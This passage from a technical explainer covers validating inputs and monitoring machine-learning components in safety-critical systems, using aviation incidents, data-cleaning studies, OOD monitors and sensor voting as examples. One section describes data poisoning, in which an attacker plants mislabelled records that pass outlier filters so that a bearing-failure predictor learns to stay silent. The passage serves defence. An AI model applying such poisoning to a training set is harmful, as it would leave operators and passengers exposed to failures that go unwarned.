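| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds, second spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computers never rejected source 1. The limit on the rate of change, which normally kept sudden errors out, now delayed the return to the correct value. Two protective functions responded to the false angle with 4° and 6° of nose-down elevator, 10° in total. The pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

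Averaging also hid the size of the error. If the value in use had been above 30°, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the 4° function. The faulty reading of 50.6° was far above that limit, but its average with 2.3° was below it. A spike of more than 57.7° would have raised the average above 30° and so caused a weaker pitch-down.

The aircraft descended 690 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, less severe pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

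The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is acceptable under certification guidance for an effect of this severity. But this record contained very few flights with repeated spikes. The ATSB found only three such failures of this type of data unit in 128 million hours of operation. One was in September 2006, on the same aircraft and with the same unit. The spikes continued for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path, presumably because no two of them had the necessary timing.

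The manufacturer's analysis of how the unit's components could fail did not identify frequent data spikes. Airbus's safety assessment included a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it listed was two sources giving wrong values at the same time, a problem that falls under the comparison of duplicate sensors. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had very few.

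According to the ATSB, engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the rules treated every type of input, especially when the software changed modes. Such a search can be manageable for a small piece of software. At 25 samples a second, two spikes of up to one second each can combine in fewer than 20,000 ways within the 1.2-second hold if we ignore their height, but nobody had a reason to test pairs of spikes.

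Airbus first told crews to switch off a data unit that showed a related fault. It then changed the software, as the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes. The new version still averages sources 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold. Under the old rules, a source could remain in use no matter how many short spikes it sent. The new version monitors each source for oscillation and rejects an oscillating source for the rest of the flight.

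A hold on the invented train would need similar precautions. The software should check the first reading after the hold as it would any other. If that reading fails, the software should switch to the second sensor or stop using the predictor, because a second hold would rely on an even older temperature. The software should also count the flags, so that it stops using a sensor with ten spikes in ten minutes even if each spike is brief.

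### Removing values from training data

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) examines data sets of material properties extracted from scientific publications, in which some values are wrong by a factor of ten or more. When 15% of the values were wrong, the average error of a model trained on all of them rose by 32%, from 0.132 to 0.175 decades. A decade is a factor of ten, so a typical prediction went from being off by a factor of about 1.36 to about 1.50. Cleaning the data and repairing misplaced powers of ten reduced the error to 0.136 decades.

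Cleaning also removes correct values, especially when errors are rare. The share of flagged values that were actually wrong fell from 85% when 15% of all values were wrong to 55% when only 5% were. An alternative is to keep every value but give suspicious ones less weight in training. This method's error was 0.140, almost as low as with full cleaning, and *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* recommends it as the safer choice where exceptional values are likely.

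In other data sets, removal brings no benefit. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three detectors of wrong labels to 870,514 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598, less than 1% of the total. Neither removing these apps nor reversing their labels improved the model's ability to rank apps that later disappeared from the store above those that stayed. Correcting so few labels could hardly change an average over the whole test set, and removing the apps also removed useful information.

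How much flagged data is removed can matter more than whether any is removed. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) measured the effect in five regions with macro-F1, a score that gives every crop type equal weight and counts both missed and false identifications. The best treatment in each region raised the score by 1.2 to 3.4 points, with a mean of 2.1. A developer who must choose one treatment in advance should expect a smaller gain. Removing every flagged sample was the worst policy on average, because it discarded difficult borderline samples that were sometimes correct.

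*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) shows on two image collections that one cleaning method can appear better than another simply because the two remove different numbers of records. Comparing methods at equal numbers of removed records avoids this problem. The paper's tests used artificial errors, so the size of the effect in real archives remains uncertain.

An average score can hide the loss of rare valid values. If a filter deleted every sudden temperature jump from the invented train's records, nearly all the deleted values would be faults, and the predictor's average error might well fall. But the filter would also delete the jumps from the two burning bearings, so the predictor could not learn what a burning bearing looks like.

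Weather forecasting offers some evidence of how learned models handle rare extremes. Earlier evaluations found substantial weaknesses in forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones, which raised concerns that the models succeed only in conditions common in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. Both operational models improved on a conventional forecasting system by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, so rarity alone doesn't make a learned model fail. However, the evaluation did not remove storms from the training data, so it cannot show how much of this skill depends on them.

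### The Antarctic ozone readings

In a well-known story about discarded outliers, a NASA satellite measured the ozone hole over Antarctica first, but the software threw away the unusually low readings, and British scientists made the discovery instead. Pukelsheim had heard a version that blamed robust statistics, the family of methods that includes the median-based rule, and asked NASA what had happened (*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, 1990).

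Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software had flagged the readings, not deleted them. It flagged anything below 180 Dobson units, which measure the total ozone overhead, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed a sudden increase in flags.

The NASA team suspected an instrument fault and compared the satellite readings with those from the only ground station whose data it had, at the South Pole. That station reported a normal 300 units, but this was wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths. The satellite readings were rare but valid. The NASA team came to trust its data and submitted a conference abstract in late 1984, but the British team published first, in May 1985.

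The popular version is partly right, because the software did reject many of the Antarctic readings. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that it interpreted measurements using 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process values far outside that range. The team recovered the rejected readings by extrapolating from the profiles for 200 and 250 units, which was possible only because the original measurements still existed.

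Bhartia and McPeters worked on the NASA data and had an interest in defending their team. Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, was more critical. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's article *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data while nobody looked at it. But he also said that NASA had kept the data and had known of the low values before his paper appeared. The 1984 abstract supports the NASA team's claim that it already knew of the low values.

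The team could correct its mistake because it had kept the flagged readings. A training set of only unflagged readings would have omitted the ozone hole. Another simple safeguard, suggested by Farman's complaint, is to report how much data the software rejects each month. A few flags among millions of readings may be noise, but a sudden cluster over one region needs an explanation.

### Testing on data cleaner than the live feed

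Removing rare valid values from the test data as well as the training data would hide the harm to the predictor. If the filter deletes the records of the two burning bearings from the whole archive, the predictor cannot learn from them, and the test cannot show that it would miss a burning bearing.

Deleting faulty inputs from the test data also makes the result too optimistic. Suppose 5% of the ten-minute windows on the invented train contain a flagged value, and the predictor is right in 99% of the other windows but in only 80% of these. A test on clean windows alone would show an error rate of 1%. In service the rate would be

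0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

almost twice as high. If the control function instead uses the fallback in every flagged window, the predictor's error rate in the remaining windows is indeed 1%. The test report should then also state that the predictor is out of service 5% of the time. The availability cost is 4%, because the predictor would have been right in four-fifths of the rejected windows.

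When engineers fill gaps in archived data, they can use later readings that the software on a moving train wouldn't have yet. For example, they can fill a gap between readings of 72 and 74 °C with 73 °C. A fair test therefore replays the raw recordings, including their gaps and delays, through the same checks and replacements that the train uses.

Wrong labels in the test data can make a correct prediction count as an error. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps* left such labels in its test set, which may have hidden part of the benefit of cleaning. In the crop study, cleaning the test labels raised the score of an unchanged model in every region. Part of that gain may come from more accurate measurement, but if the cleaning also removed difficult samples with correct labels, it made the test easier. Both effects raise the score, so someone has to inspect a sample of the removed labels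 to tell them apart.

### Training data planted by an attacker

Outlier removal is designed for accidental errors, but an attacker who can add records to a training set may plant false ones, an attack called data poisoning. Removal will catch crude attempts, such as thousands of bearing temperatures recorded as 900 °C. It also limits how far each remaining record can shift an average. Suppose healthy bearings average 60 °C and the filter removes everything above 85 °C. If planted records at 85 °C make up 5% of the remaining data, they raise the average by only 1.25 °C.

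The protection is much weaker against an attacker who knows or can guess the limits. For example, the attacker could add records in which an ordinary combination of speed, load and temperature precedes a bearing failure, but label the bearing as healthy. Every number would pass the filter, and the predictor could learn to give no warning in that situation. The attacker could also add many moderately high temperatures to shift the limits, or many ordinary ones so that records of real fires look more extreme and the filter deletes them.

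Engineers therefore also need to control who can add or change records and track where each one came from. For the invented train, they could compare every "healthy" label with the workshop's inspection report for that bearing, provided the attacker cannot edit the reports too.

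## Inputs unlike the data the model was trained on

Planted records can pass an outlier filter because every number in them is ordinary. The same problem can arise with camera images, even without an attacker. Each pixel of a colour image consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Suppose a model has learned to find runways in pictures of landings in clear daylight. Images of a snow-covered runway, a car park and random noise would all pass a range check, because every pixel has a legal value.

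Tighter limits for individual pixels would not help, since the same pixel may show sky during one landing and asphalt during the next. Applying the Mahalanobis distance directly to the pixels is also impractical, because an image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers and the covariance matrix would have more than 600 billion entries. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the EU's aviation safety agency and the software company Daedalean, the images a camera can actually take fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part is difficult to describe.

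An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data the model was trained on. It is hard to decide what counts as unlike and to know whether the difference matters.

### Three sets of inputs

An OOD input can still lie inside the ODD, and the model may still handle it correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope and write it as

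D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. A retrained model has a different scope. Nobody can look up during operation whether an input belongs to it, because that would require the correct answer.

The invented train shows how the ODD, the training data and the model's scope can overlap. Its ODD covers outdoor temperatures from −25 to 40 °C, and its archive includes light loads in summer but no heavy ones. Suppose the archive also includes records from a few nights at −30 °C.

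| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Does the model get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy bearing under a light load in summer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A healthy bearing under a heavy load at 38 °C outside | Yes | No | Yes |
| An overheating bearing under a heavy load at 38 °C outside | Yes | No | No |
| A healthy bearing at −30 °C outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| An overheating bearing with both sensors stuck at 71 °C | Yes | Yes | No |

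Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories and is right 93.7% of the time. When they brightened the test pictures by a factor of 2, accuracy fell to 80.4%. It fell to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. There is no obvious point in this series where the pictures become OOD. A monitor that rejected everything from factor 2 upwards would discard about four correct answers for every error at factor 2.

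The classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images, misclassifying 127 of the 50,000 on which its developers had trained it. "Familiar" is also a vague term for images. Guérin and colleagues point out that in a space with so many dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images, so only the training images are clearly familiar. This weakens the hope that a model can safely fill in the gaps between its examples.

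### How monitors score unfamiliarity

Most monitors first reduce each image to a smaller set of numbers. Cima and colleagues explain that if these numbers do not follow the distribution seen in training, neither do the images, but that the images may still be unfamiliar even when the numbers look normal.

The simplest reduction uses a few properties of the whole image. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, use four of them to monitor a model that looks for people on the landing site of an air taxi. Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255, and saturation is the average strength of the colours. The edge measure is the share of pixels that stand out after a filter for sharp transitions. Entropy measures how varied the grey values are:

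H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit. One that uses all 256 grey values equally often has 8 bits, the maximum. If someone shuffled all the pixels of a runway image at random, the picture would become unrecognisable, yet its brightness, saturation and entropy would stay exactly the same. Only the edge measure would change.

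In a flight test, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over a drone's camera lens to imitate a blurred view. The images' brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed from those on the other flights. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any limit between these values would have separated the images perfectly. The test covered only one kind of blur on one flight, and the monitor detected it only because its designers had included an edge measure.

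Many systems adjust an image's brightness before it reaches the model. Cima and colleagues warn that a very dark image may contain less information than a bright one even after this correction. A monitor that measured brightness only after the adjustment would not detect the problem.

Other monitors learn the reduction from data. An autoencoder is a neural network whose first half compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose second half rebuilds the image from that list. It tends to rebuild images well if they resemble its training images and badly otherwise. The monitor rejects an image if the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, is too large. SMIRK, an experimental braking system that detects pedestrians, uses a monitor of this type. Such a monitor may accept an unfamiliar image if it is plain, because an autoencoder may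 rebuild an empty grey sky well even if it never saw one in training.

A monitor can also use the model's features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image before producing its answer. There are far fewer features than pixels, so the Mahalanobis distance becomes practical. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots safely, measures this distance for a network that predicts danger. In a task with a USB cable, the distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar runs and was above 8.5 in runs with distracting objects or different cables. The gap shows that the inputs had changed a great deal, but not whether the predictions were wrong.

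Confidence scores come from the model's output. The simplest is the highest softmax probability, and a low value leads to rejection. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, however. Raw outputs of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.9995, and so do 3, −5 and −6. The energy score keeps the overall size of the outputs by using

ln(Σ exp(vᵢ)),

where vᵢ are the raw outputs. This is about 10.0 in one case and 3.0 in the other, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

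### Single inputs and drift

Each of these scores applies to a single input. A drift test compares a window of recent inputs with the training data and can detect changes too small to show in any one of them.

Suppose a new grease raises the average temperature of healthy bearings on the invented train from 60 to 64 °C. With a standard deviation of 10 °C, a reading of 64 °C is 0.4 standard deviations above the old mean, so no monitor would reject it. But the average of 400 independent readings has a standard error of 10/√400 = 0.5 °C, so an average of 64 °C is eight standard errors above the old mean. Kaakai and colleagues doubted that a monitor could detect a novelty such as the new grease. A drift test, which compares averages in this way, can at least show that something has changed, but not why. Readings taken ten seconds apart on the same bearing are not independent, so in practice the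 average has to cover a longer window.

A drift test is poor at finding single faults, because one burning bearing at 180 °C among 400 readings raises the average by only 0.3 °C. A rejected input should trigger the fallback within seconds, whereas drift should lead engineers to investigate and perhaps retrain the model.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes several kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, like the one caused by the new grease. Label drift is a change in the mix of predictions, such as a rise in the share of bearings predicted to overheat. Operators often track both instead of measuring accuracy, because they do not learn the correct answers in time.

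Neither substitute is dependable for concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. If the workshop fitted bearings that fail sooner at the same temperatures, the readings before a failure could look the same as those from the old bearings. The operator would discover the change only from workshop inspections or failures.

### The runway experiment

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for each of the three sets on one task. A small object-detection model, YOLOv5-n, draws a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. Other software could then calculate the aircraft's position from the box.

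The declared ODD requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a single, fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone. For example, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4° to either side.

The data set contained 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio. Its makers had created it for this task, but only 7,868 of the images (64%) lay inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the images outside it and split the others by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five different runways for validation. Images of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

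They placed three monitors in series:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. In flight, these would come from other sensors, such as GPS. It does not check the weather, which the data set does not record.
- The OOD monitor computes the same four image properties as Torens and colleagues. It rejects an image if any property is at an extreme of the training distribution.
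- The model-scope monitor runs after the model. It groups the features of correct detections from training, draws a box around the values in each group, and rejects a new detection whose features fall outside every box.

Researchers usually present monitors based on a model's features or confidence as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Dario and colleagues instead classify them as model-scope monitors, because unusual feature values may result from an unusual image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

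The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as correct only if the model's box and the true box shared at least 70% of their combined area. Dario and colleagues treated an image as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. They then divided the images among three measures, each a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected.
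- Residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- Availability cost, as before, is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate, which was 20.2%. The last column of the table is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
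|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, 1,000 images would produce 97 rejected errors, 105 accepted errors, 311 rejected correct answers and 487 accepted correct answers.

The residual hazard fell by almost half, but mainly because the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images. Their combined safety gain was 9.7%, while rejecting the same share of images at random would have given 8.2% (0.408 × 20.2%). The OOD monitor had a gain of 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for random rejection, and the ODD monitor had a gain of 4.6%, compared with 4.1%. Only the model-scope monitor did much better than random rejection, with a gain of 4.0% compared with 2.1%.

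Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, because the gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But the three separate gains add up to 12.7%, which is more than the combined gain, so the monitors caught some of the same errors.

The ODD monitor gained so little because the model was right almost as often outside the cone (about 78% of images) as inside it (80%). Torens and colleagues found a much larger difference in their drone flights. Over all flights, 74% of their model's detections were real and it found 51% of the mannequins that stood in for people, compared with 96% and 87% within the ODD. The tests deliberately went far outside the ODD, with flights at 10 and 80 metres instead of 20 to 50, and with the camera tilted by 45°. The value of an ODD check therefore depends on how far outside the limits a system goes and how quickly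 the model's performance drops there.

### Corrupted runway images

In a further test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the 2,212 images with five effects at three strengths each. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not react. The table shows four of the 15 results for the OOD monitor alone.

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
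|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Severe brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% |

Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel. At the mildest strength, the monitor caught every error only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the model was right in 68.1% of them.

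Medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, had the opposite result. The model's error rate almost doubled, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of the clean ones, and about 85% of the errors got through. Adding the model-scope monitor reduced the residual hazard to 27.5%, but 71% of the errors still got through. An edge measure had been enough to detect tape on a lens, but this monitor also included one and barely responded to frosted blur, so success with one blur is weak evidence of success with another.

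Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare. This is reasonable for fog, which the declared ODD excludes, and for noise from a failing camera. But this reasoning does not justify rejecting clean images, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The residual hazard of 10.5% would also be hard to accept, although software that combines successive images might correct some of the errors. The OOD monitor was deliberately simple, so these monitors' results do not establish the best performance achievable.

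### Detecting unfamiliar inputs or predicting errors

An error rate measured in testing applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test data. For any other input, developers have no measurement to rely on, and a correct answer may be luck. Cima and colleagues therefore regard out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as an essential component, and they want engineers to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs go undetected.

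Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's wrong answers it rejects, because wrong answers cause the harm. To test whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is an adequate substitute, they simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 data sets with two networks each. In some data sets, the OOD images showed things for which the model had no category, so the model was bound to get them wrong. Even on those data sets, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse on images altered by blur, brightness or an attack, and it also rejected many correct answers. Comparing six real monitors by how well they detected OOD images also did not reliably identify the ones that caught the most errors.

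This argument affects which data a monitor should be fitted to. Developers usually use all of the training data, including examples that the model gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those examples out, one monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

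Supporters of OOD detection can reply that counting errors requires correct answers, which developers have only for conditions they have already collected data on. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding OOD images to the test data. This helps with foreseen changes but cannot measure how a monitor will respond to unforeseen ones.

A model-scope monitor also depends on the model it checks. In the runway experiment, severe Gaussian noise raised the model's error rate to 81.6%, and the model-scope monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image. On clean images, the model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor but reduced availability by less than half as much. These results support the order Dario and colleagues propose, in which an OOD monitor removes clearly abnormal images before a model-scope monitor checks the rest.

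Cima and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both approaches. A monitor that recognised every unsafe image might have to be as complex as the model itself, and putting that complexity into the model would then probably be better. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, so an aircraft whose monitors reject four images in ten still needs another way to find the runway. They reject the idea that a monitor can replace evidence about the model, though they do not oppose monitors.

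### Detectors under new kinds of shift

A detector that works well on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) compares nine detectors, all using the same image-processing network, on everyday photographs and on microscope images of tissue. It measures the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing achieves 50%, and a lower result means the detector tends to rank familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

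| Detector | Photographs | Tissue, unfamiliar types | Tissue, unrelated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 98.5% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Highest softmax probability | 87.9% | 29.9% | 40.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.1% | 79.6% | 53.5% |

The energy score was the best detector on these photographs but worse than guessing on unfamiliar types of tissue. The Mahalanobis distance performed much better on those tissues, but none of the nine detectors did much better than guessing on tissue from an unrelated source. A developer who chose a detector by its results on photographs would not have known about either failure.

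Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to test the detectors on a small labelled sample from the place of use. A detector with a result A on that sample receives the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1).

A result of 80% gives a weight of 0.6, and anything at or below 50% gives zero. All nine detectors combined with equal weights scored 68.6% on unfamiliar tissue types, and these weights raised the score to 78.7%. SABRE uses language models to choose which detectors to run on each image, but choosing at random with the same weights worked just as well. The benefit therefore came from the labelled sample, and as few as 50 examples were enough to exclude the four misleading detectors. The sample has to include unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. A hospital may be able to collect unfamiliar images before it installs a system, but it cannot collect examples of changes it has not foreseen.

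A detector that reliably separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs may still not show why an input is unfamiliar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to different kinds of unfamiliar image. The detectors scored every kind differently from familiar images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. On an aircraft, a dirty lens and fog could produce the same high score, but switching to a second camera would help only with the dirty lens.

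## Consistency between duplicate sensors

Duplicate sensors measure the same quantity at nearly the same place, so comparing them can expose faulty values that look ordinary. On the invented train, a reading of 63 °C passes every limit and statistical rule, but it becomes suspicious once the other sensor on the same bearing reads 71 °C. Similarly, a second camera can help an aircraft's software tell fog from a dirty lens, because fog blurs both pictures and dirt usually blurs only one.

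When two sensors disagree, the software can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. It could average the readings to 67 °C, which would be wrong if either sensor were right. It could use the higher reading, which protects against fires but lets a sensor that reads too high cause false alarms. It could also stop using the predictor for that bearing and switch to the fallback.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them with a third can identify the wrong one, provided the other two are correct. The French air accident investigation bureau, BEA, describes a crew whose two speed displays disagreed during a climb near London. The standby indicator matched the left display, so the crew quickly saw that the right display was incorrect.

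### Comparison, voting and the middle value

Suppose engineers add a third sensor to a bearing, and the three read 71, 72 and 63 °C. The software calculates the difference between each pair (1, 8 and 9 °C) and compares it with a limit of 3 °C. The third sensor is in both pairs that exceed the limit, so a majority vote rejects it and keeps the other two. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a door is closed, the software takes the value that most of the sensors report.

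Middle-value selection sorts the three sensor readings and uses the middle one, with no limit set on how far they may differ. If one sensor is faulty, the result lies within the range of the two healthy readings, however large the error.

| Readings (°C) | Majority vote with a 3 °C limit | Middle value (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 71, 72, 63 | Rejects 63 | 71 |
| 71, 72, 310 | Rejects 310 | 72 |
| 70, 72.5, 75 | Unclear, because 72.5 agrees with both of the others but they disagree | 72.5 |
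| 62, 62, 120, when the bearing is at 120 | Rejects 120 | 62 |

Middle-value selection can hide a failure. The output still looks normal with one dead sensor, so nobody has a reason to repair anything until another sensor fails. Engineers therefore often use the middle value as the output and also compare the sensors to find and reject faulty ones. After a rejection, only two sensors remain, and a disagreement between them won't show which one is wrong.

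In the last row of the table, two loose sensors measure the air beside a burning bearing, and both methods discard the only correct reading.

### Setting the limit

The limit has to be wide enough for normal noise. Suppose the two sensors on each bearing take a reading every second for the comparison, and the predictor receives every tenth reading as before. Each sensor has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference has a standard deviation of

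√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 °C.

A limit of 3 °C is 4.24 of these standard deviations, and noise alone exceeds it about 2.2 times in 100,000 comparisons. At one comparison per second, a healthy pair running around the clock would raise about two false alarms a day. All 64 pairs would raise about 92 in an 18-hour day.

Engineers can remove these alarms by requiring several exceedances in a row. If each comparison exceeds the limit with probability p, the average wait for k exceedances in a row is

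(1/pᵏ − 1)/(1 − p)

readings. The table shows the average wait for one pair of sensors.

| True difference between the sensors | One exceedance | Three in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 13 hours | 3 million years | Practically never |
| 2 °C | 13 seconds | 37 minutes | 3,800 years |
| 3 °C | 2 seconds | 14 seconds | 34 minutes |
| 5 °C | 1 second | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |

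Requiring three in a row practically eliminates false alarms and delays the alarm for a 5 °C fault by only two seconds, but it delays the alarm much longer for faults below the limit. The figure of three million years also holds only if the noise in one second is unrelated to the noise in the next. Electrical interference lasting five seconds could trigger the alarm at any time.

Averaging is better at finding small, steady faults. The average of ten successive differences has a standard deviation of 0.22 °C, so the limit can drop to 1.5 °C with almost no false alarms. A steady 2 °C fault would then nearly always trigger an alarm within ten seconds. However, one spike of 310 °C shifts the average by about 24 °C, so the software should remove isolated spikes before averaging.

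Healthy sensors can also differ permanently. The supplier promised an accuracy of ±2 °C, so one sensor may always read 2 °C too high and the other 2 °C too low. A limit of 3 °C would reject this pair although both sensors meet their specification. The integrator could widen the limit to about 7 °C, or measure the pair's usual difference while the train stands cold overnight and subtract it from later comparisons. This correction should never exceed 4 °C, because a larger difference means at least one sensor no longer meets its specification.

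### The Boeing 737 MAX

A duplicate sensor is useful only if the software reads it. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Neither these accidents nor the Airbus cases below involved a machine-learning component.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage. When the angle was high, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It was meant to make the control column feel as heavy as regulations require in conditions the aircraft rarely enters. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS used readings from only one of the two sensors. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a replacement that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated.

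The faulty signal persisted, so each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric trim switches, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds after they released the switches. Together, these commands could move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the control column alone. The aircraft's displays could show a message when the two sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

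In the redesigned system, both flight control computers receive both angles and process them as follows:

- If the angles differ by more than 5.5° for a specified time, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes. A caution light informs the crew.
- If the difference is 5.5° or less, the computers take the middle of three numbers, which are the two current angles and the previous result.
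- MCAS can issue only one nose-down command each time the angle becomes high, and a separate limit preserves enough control for the pilots.

Boeing based the 5.5° limit on the sensors' tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. As on the train, the limit must allow for normal differences between working sensors.

The middle-value step keeps small oscillations in one sensor out of the result. Suppose one sensor stays at 3° while the other swings between 1° and 5°. If the previous result was 3°, the middle value remains 3°, while an average would swing between 2° and 4°. But the step can follow a stuck sensor. If one sensor sticks at 3° while the true angle rises to 8°, the difference of 5° is within the limit. The middle of 8°, 3° and the previous result of 3° is still 3°, so MCAS receives an angle that is 5° too low.

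The message for the pilots appears if the angles differ by more than 10° for more than ten seconds. It is now active on every 737 MAX. A steady difference of 7° would disable MCAS and trigger the caution light but not this message.

With only two sensors, the computers cannot identify the faulty one, so they disable the function. This is reasonable for MCAS, which the aircraft seldom needs, but would be unacceptable for a function needed throughout the flight. European regulators asked for an additional source of angle-of-attack data, which could help identify the faulty sensor.

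If a broken electrical circuit reveals the fault, however, the unit that reads the sensor marks its value as invalid, and MCAS continues with the other sensor without a comparison. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one occurred anyway, the new limits would restrict MCAS to a single command. The probability estimate depends on the failures being independent, and two incidents on Airbus aircraft show how sensors can fail together.

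### Two frozen vanes that agreed

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean on 27 November 2008 during a check flight at the end of its lease from Air New Zealand, killing all seven people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days earlier without properly masking the angle-of-attack sensors, and water entered at least two of the three. The A320 heats the sensors' vanes, which are outside the fuselage, but not the interior of the sensors. The water froze during the cruise, and vanes 1 and 2 stuck near 4°, within about half a degree of each other.

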